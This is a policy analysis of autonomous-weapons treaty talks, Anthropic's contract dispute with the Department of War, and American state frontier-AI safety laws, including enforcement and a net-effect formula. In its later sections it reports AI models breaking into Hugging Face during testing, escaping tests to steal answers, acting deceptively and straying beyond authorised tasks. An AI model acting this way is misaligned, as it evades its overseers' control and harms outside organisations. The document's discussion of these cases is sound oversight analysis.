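The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that decides by consensus. An expert group made some progress in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

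By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement. A year earlier, 42 had signed a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, but support had clearly grown. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the most ambitious group, which wanted a treaty within a year, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) explains. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The three account for about 44% of the world's military spending.

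Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, so delegates held all the week's discussions informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the main proposal, which began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

| When | What the draft said |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate" |
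| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappeared |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even after the majority had stopped insisting on a treaty. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, but the news agencies' accounts agree on the main points. The members will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may or may not be binding.

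According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass was half empty as well as half full (the Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026). The agreement keeps a protocol possible, but any CCW member can still block one, and *Bot Mutiny* notes that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

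A consensus rule gives Panama and Russia equal pivotal power over a treaty's text, since either can block it. But Panama's absence would barely reduce the treaty's coverage, while Russia's would leave out a country fighting a major war.

Even a country that supports a ban may define the banned weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, China listed the features that make an autonomous weapon "unacceptable", and one of them is that humans can't stop it once it has started. Nearly every weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, so China could join a treaty based on it without giving up much.

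### What happened after the landmine and cluster bomb bans

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to two earlier bans that went ahead without the leading military powers. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), after talks there produced too little. Campaigners for the two bans publish stockpile figures in the annual reports of the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor.

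| | Antipersonnel landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in early 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | The same five, and Ukraine |
| Stockpiles that members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | Almost 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million bomblets |
| Withdrawals | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

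Destroying the mines was a real achievement because nobody can lay them now. But countries outside the landmine treaty still have roughly 45 million mines, and Russia holds more than half of them. Although more than four fifths of the world's countries had joined the treaty, members had owned only about 55% of the combined 100 million mines. Some members would have scrapped old mines without a treaty, for the same reason that willing governments signed the IMF's rules.

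It is harder to judge whether stigma changed the behaviour of countries that did not join the bans. The United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and under Presidents Obama and Biden it adopted policies that followed much of the mine ban treaty everywhere except Korea. However, the treaty can't have caused the United States to stop exporting mines, because it did so in 1992, five years before the treaty. For cluster munitions, the evidence includes the decision by Textron, the last American manufacturer, to stop making them in 2016. Textron cited the political climate among its reasons, even though the United States had never joined the ban.

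The war in Ukraine then made these weapons much more valuable. Russia has laid mines across large areas since 2022, and both sides have used cluster munitions. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, when ordinary shells were running short, and approved sending antipersonnel mines in 2024. Stigma appears to have restrained the United States while it had little need for the weapons, but not once an ally needed them badly.

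The war also led some members to leave. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. The five withdrawals from the landmine treaty took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, and all five countries border Russia. Ukraine, a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a withdrawal take effect while the withdrawing country is at war.

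Four of the five countries that left the landmine treaty (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) had abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, as had Ukraine. Governments that expect to fight Russia seem reluctant to give up any weapon that Russia will keep. A powerful country can therefore reduce a treaty's coverage by staying out, and reduce it further by making membership feel dangerous to its neighbours.

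### The case for going ahead anyway

The best reason to make a treaty without the leading powers is that they won't be the only users of autonomous weapons for long. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned in November that these weapons could soon become widely accessible. Drone strikes are already killing civilians in Sudan's civil war. If 100 countries agreed not to make, sell or allow the transit of certain weapons, armed groups and smaller armies would have fewer suppliers, even if the United States and Russia changed nothing.

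A treaty would also give campaigners, courts and investors a clear standard to use against those outside it. Textron's decision suggests that this can affect companies in countries that have not joined a ban. If a new government in Washington or Moscow wanted to join, willing states would already have written the text. A text that requires consensus may be too weak to be worth joining.

Tariq Rauf, the former International Atomic Energy Agency official who described the Geneva week to Deen, expects the most committed countries to consider an "Oslo Process", named after the talks that produced the cluster munitions ban. He thinks this depends on whether the next two years of CCW talks achieve anything and whether the majority is willing to negotiate elsewhere.

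Landmines are an encouraging comparison partly because the strongest armies could do without them, but those armies are much less likely to think they can do without AI. Deen quotes US defence secretary Pete Hegseth calling drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation and saying they caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones were not autonomous weapons in the proposed treaty's sense, and ABC News reports that, according to activists, drones that strike targets independently are not yet widely used. But a software update could give a remotely piloted drone that ability, so armies that depend on drones have a strong reason to keep the option.

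A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than a ban on mines. Inspectors could watch a member blow up its mines and count the empty crates, but an army could install the software that makes a weapon autonomous the night before an attack. A treaty could instead require records of who approved each strike. Governments would then have to show those records to someone, and few would do so during a war.

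A treaty signed only by willing states would therefore do more to limit the spread of finished weapons than to restrain the armies that develop them. It would still be worth having if the main danger is that warlords and smaller states will buy autonomous weapons. But it would do almost nothing to prevent an accidental war between the United States and China unless they joined.

### Anthropic's contract with the Department of War

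In early 2026 the American company Anthropic tried to use a contract to impose limits on the United States that no treaty had imposed. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on some of the department's classified networks.

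Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do with data the government can legally buy.

The department wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Officials said they did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic feared, but that elected governments and the law should decide how the military operates, not a supplier. That is a serious argument, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The reply is that a company may normally choose what it sells, and the department could have bought from someone else.

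If the officials were telling the truth, the two exceptions ruled out nothing the department planned to do, and would matter only if those plans changed. The department's determination to remove them suggests that they limited it in some way, but it may have been objecting to the principle of having them.

Amodei refused to give way by the department's deadline of 27 February. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Congress created the power to apply this label mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

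Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the company's right to free speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained barred from defence contracts. Both decisions were interim, and neither required the department to accept the two exceptions, since Lin made clear that it was free to stop buying Claude.

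The department quickly found other suppliers. xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model on classified networks for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February deadline. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and relied heavily on existing law and department policy, including the directive on autonomous weapons, for those limits.

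The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude took some work, so Anthropic's refusal might have delayed a forbidden use by a few months. The refusal could not have prevented that use for long, because the department needed only one capable supplier willing to accept its terms. Even if all four companies had insisted on the same exceptions, the department could have run a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier could object. Congress could write the two exceptions into law, which would bind the department whichever model it used.

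## Assessing the American rules for frontier developers

Congress has not passed a safety law for civilian AI either, so the main American rules for frontier developers come from three states and a voluntary accord with the White House. Assessing them takes seven steps: naming the harm, finding the decision point, listing the actors who could cause the harm, measuring coverage, asking what those actors did before the rules, looking for displacement, and checking enforcement. The result can differ a lot between harms, so this section follows two. In the first, a customer uses a publicly sold model to attack other people's computers. In the second, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into an outside organisation while its developer is still testing it.

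### What the four safeguards require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two states copied much of it. The law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

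New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version has lower fines and omits outside audits and whistleblower protection. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the new maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, the same as California's maximum for any violation.

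Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent third parties to audit large developers' compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had no dates until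 the companies agreed on some in December.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | First deadlines 31 December 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same revenue threshold | Six signatories |
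| Incident reports to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) is the source for the Illinois reporting time. CSIS gives 15 days instead, but its analysis ended before the governor signed the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the law taking effect in two stages.

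### Two harms, as the laws define them

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

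That definition excludes much of the first harm. If a customer guides a model step by step through a break-in at a hospital, a human is supervising the attack, and the damage will probably be far below $1 billion. A developer that builds safeguards against huge autonomous attacks will presumably stop some of the smaller, guided ones too, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

SB 53 covers the second harm better than the EU's AI Act does, because its definition includes risks from developing a model and has no general exemption for testing. But the size requirement still applies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Even a complete loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer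 to get round its controls can also be reportable, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether escaping from a test to steal the answers fits that description, but I think such an escape usually doesn't have to be reported.

The accord is the only one of the four safeguards that names the second harm directly. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to prevent models from getting into other people's computers "in unintended ways". The promise sets no minimum level of damage, so the accord fits the harm better than the other three safeguards do, but nobody can enforce it in court.

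### Who could stop them

A developer can prevent misuse of its model when it decides whether to release the model and, later, whom to serve. None of the three state laws lets a state block a release. CSIS notes that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have made developers hold back high-risk models, but legislators removed that duty. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required checks on some customers, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

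For the agent under test, harm is decided when staff choose what the agent can connect to and who watches it, and only the developer is present then. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover models that get around oversight, but the state may not receive a summary until three months later. An outside auditor might notice weak containment earlier if they check test environments as well as finished models.

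### Which developers the rules reach

Three states can regulate most American frontier developers because the industry is concentrated. Five of the six companies in the accord have their headquarters in California, and SpaceX is in Texas. The other five would gain little by moving, because SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't mention location and the RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop or operate in New York. The three states have about a fifth of the American population, so a developer would have to give up many customers to avoid their laws. A safety framework also describes how a whole company works, so writing a separate one for Texas would save almost nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have in effect set a national standard.

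The number of companies above the compute threshold is less certain. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's strictest duties apply but the state laws don't. By that count, the state laws would cover two developers, but this is probably too low because developers often keep their training compute secret, and SB 53's threshold also includes the computation used to refine a model after its first training run.

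SB 53 gives smaller developers lighter duties. A company that trains a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year must still report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so California's attorney general can't use it to fine a smaller one. A developer whose models all stay below the threshold has no duties under SB 53, even if one of those models is very good at hacking.

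Chinese developers are mostly outside the American rules in practice. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold and could meet California's definition if it trained a large enough model, but the state would have trouble getting evidence from Alibaba's offices in Hangzhou. Moonshot and Z.ai, which published the leading open-weight models of late 2026, may not have enough revenue to qualify as large developers. None of these three companies signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it either, but they would still have duties under the state laws if they trained a large enough model.

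### What developers did before the laws

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both came before SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and in February 2025 Meta published its own and xAI published a draft. By then, Meta and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, in which leading AI companies promised to publish such frameworks and withhold models with unacceptable risks.

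SB 53's own findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, though some reported too little. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments and found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. Legislators dropped the power to order a full shutdown, the duty to withhold dangerous models and, outside Illinois, compulsory audits. If companies fight hardest against rules that would constrain them, the surviving provisions are the ones least likely to change what they do, and excellent compliance would fit what Downs and his colleagues describe as a shallow agreement.

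However, a company can publish a framework without doing good safety work. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with large-scale biological or cyber attacks. Another assessment, by SaferAI, gave the highest-scoring company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. There was plenty of room for a law to improve practice, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and limits, so a weak framework can satisfy it.

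OpenAI provides the best evidence that companies' own standards can be costly. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

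No state law required OpenAI to hold the model back on those grounds. SB 53 could have penalised the company for breaking its own framework, but a $1 million fine is too small to explain the decision. This suggests a high q, since a developer took the expensive step without a legal order. But this is only one decision, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, European regulators had just gained the power to fine it, and the White House accord was a day away when the news came out. Shelving a release also doesn't stop the company's staff from using the model.

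### Where the activity could go

If one developer turns an attacker away, the attacker can try another developer or wait about half a year for an open-weight model with similar hacking ability. The state laws will probably drive few attackers elsewhere, because they don't require anyone to turn customers away. The accord might drive away more if auditors push companies to screen customers more strictly.

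Companies can also move activity below the thresholds without leaving the country. SB 53 makes this fairly hard to do with revenue because it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, as the evidence from bank lending suggests it should. The compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can use a large model to train a much smaller one to imitate it, a process called distillation. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models explicitly, but the final version doesn't. If the small model stays below 10^26 operations, the developer's framework doesn't have to cover it.

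Internal tests are harder to move elsewhere. A developer could run them in another state or country, but it would need its engineers, machines and unreleased models to be available there, and SB 53 would still apply to the company.

### Who checks, and what a violation costs

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law doesn't let it inspect developers or order them to stop. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

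New York may become the stronger enforcer. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, paid for by assessments on large developers, and Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can write detailed rules. However, a slow internal investigation could delay incident reports. In the memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul described the 72-hour reporting period as starting once a developer has determined that an incident occurred.

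The accord depends on the companies and on public pressure. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories promise to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The federal government has other ways to press these companies. According to CSIS, it used export controls in June 2026 to block non-Americans' access to two of Anthropic's models.

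### What a legal duty adds to a promise

Defenders of the state laws can accept that most developers already had frameworks and still argue that a law prevents backsliding when competition gets fiercer. SB 53 only partly does this. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, but it may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wanted to release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra could apparently lower its standard first and justify the change afterwards, though outsiders would at least learn about it.

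The ban on false statements seems more valuable. The value of a voluntary framework depends on how accurately the company reports whether it follows it. Under SB 53, a large developer that lies about this can face a penalty, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Whistleblowers make the ban easier to enforce, since outsiders can rarely tell what happened inside a laboratory. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. That leaves out many engineers, but California's general whistleblower law still applies to the other employees.

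Audits could add the most. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. An auditor could find a real failure, such as skipped tests, that a published framework would not reveal. But a compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its own framework, so a company with low standards could pass easily. The developer will also be the auditor's customer, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The value of audits will depend largely on how much access auditors get and whether anyone outside the company reads their full findings.

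### Rough ranges for the formula

The net-effect formula, c(1 − q)e(1 − Lk), can show how much these uncertainties matter. The ranges below are for the four safeguards taken together in 2028, after the Illinois audits begin.

| Term | Misuse of a public model | Agent under test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | Assumed, guided by the estimated American share of compute (72%) |
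| Prior compliance, q | 0.4–0.95 | 0.3–0.9 | Lower ends from headcounts, upper ends assumed |
| Reduction in remaining risk, e | 0.05–0.3 | 0.05–0.5 | Assumed |
| Leakage, L | 0.1–0.4 | 0–0.1 | Assumed |
| Relative danger of what leaks, k | 1–2 | 1 | Assumed |
| Net effect | 0.02–11% | 0.2–32% | Calculated |

Coverage is lower for misuse because attackers can already use open-weight models and because SB 53 leaves out attacks that a human supervises. The lower figure for q in the misuse column is close to the share of companies that reported substantive testing, which was three in seven. In the other column, the lower figure is the share of the accord's six signatories that have not disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests. Four have disclosed this (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), which leaves two in six, or about 0.3. Both counts are crude, and a company without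 a disclosed incident may not have noticed one.

The extremes are unlikely, because every term would have to be at its best or worst at once. The package probably does more about agents under test than about misuse, because the rules have more room to change behaviour in testing and the activity is harder to move elsewhere. Much of that advantage depends on the accord. If the companies abandoned it and the highest plausible e fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the top of the range would drop from 32% to about 13%.

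Better data on q and e would narrow the ranges most. In the misuse column, the share of activity left for the rules to change, 1 − q, varies by a factor of twelve, while coverage varies by a factor of just over two. We would therefore learn more, and probably achieve more, by finding out whether the rules in the first three states have changed anything than by adding a fourth or fifth state.

### Whether the state laws will last

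Congress could pass a federal law that overrides the state laws, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself.

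In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Trahan released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CSIS found that the draft's section on frontier models used the same main elements as the state laws. By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that they might not do so quickly.

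Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard is possible. Trump can still veto a bill.

Pre-emption would barely change which companies are covered if a federal law copied the state thresholds, because the three states already reach most of the same companies. It would mainly affect new state requirements. Illinois could add audits because no federal law prevented it, and a three-year suspension might stop them just as they were due to begin. SB 53 already allows a milder solution, in which California accepts compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own.

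### Evidence to look for in 2027 and 2028

Large developers will have to file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and the number that file will be a better measure of coverage than outside estimates of training compute. If only two companies file, the 10^26 threshold is missing most of the industry, but if eight file, the count of three models was badly out of date.

California's first summary of critical incidents is due from January 2027, along with one on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymous, but the totals should still be informative. Several developers publicly disclosed testing incidents in 2026. If the state's total for that year is zero, either the definition excludes incidents like these or companies aren't reporting them. A total larger than the number already public would be the first good sign that the law gets companies to report incidents they hadn't disclosed.

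To see whether the laws prevent backsliding, researchers can compare the frameworks from before 2026 with those of 2027 and 2028 and check whether companies raised their limits on dangerous abilities, added tests or quietly removed promises. If the frameworks stay the same while competition intensifies, that is weak evidence that the laws are holding companies to them. The evidence would be stronger if developers just below $500 million in revenue weakened theirs over the same period, although there may be too few of them for a fair comparison.

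Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, so comparing them with the six signatories is a similar test of its effect. If they hire outside auditors and set up board committees as quickly as the signatories do, the accord probably isn't the cause. If they are slower, the accord may be the cause, unless the companies that signed were the ones already planning to take these steps.

The Illinois audits should provide the most direct evidence, though perhaps not until late 2028. Suppose auditors examine six developers and find that two had failed to carry out tests their frameworks required. At most two thirds of the six would then have been complying before the audits, well below what the companies' own publications suggest. If all six pass, the significance of that result will depend on how demanding their frameworks were. The strongest evidence that the laws constrain developers would be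 a developer delaying a release or stopping a test because an auditor or a state official objected, when its own staff had been ready to go ahead.
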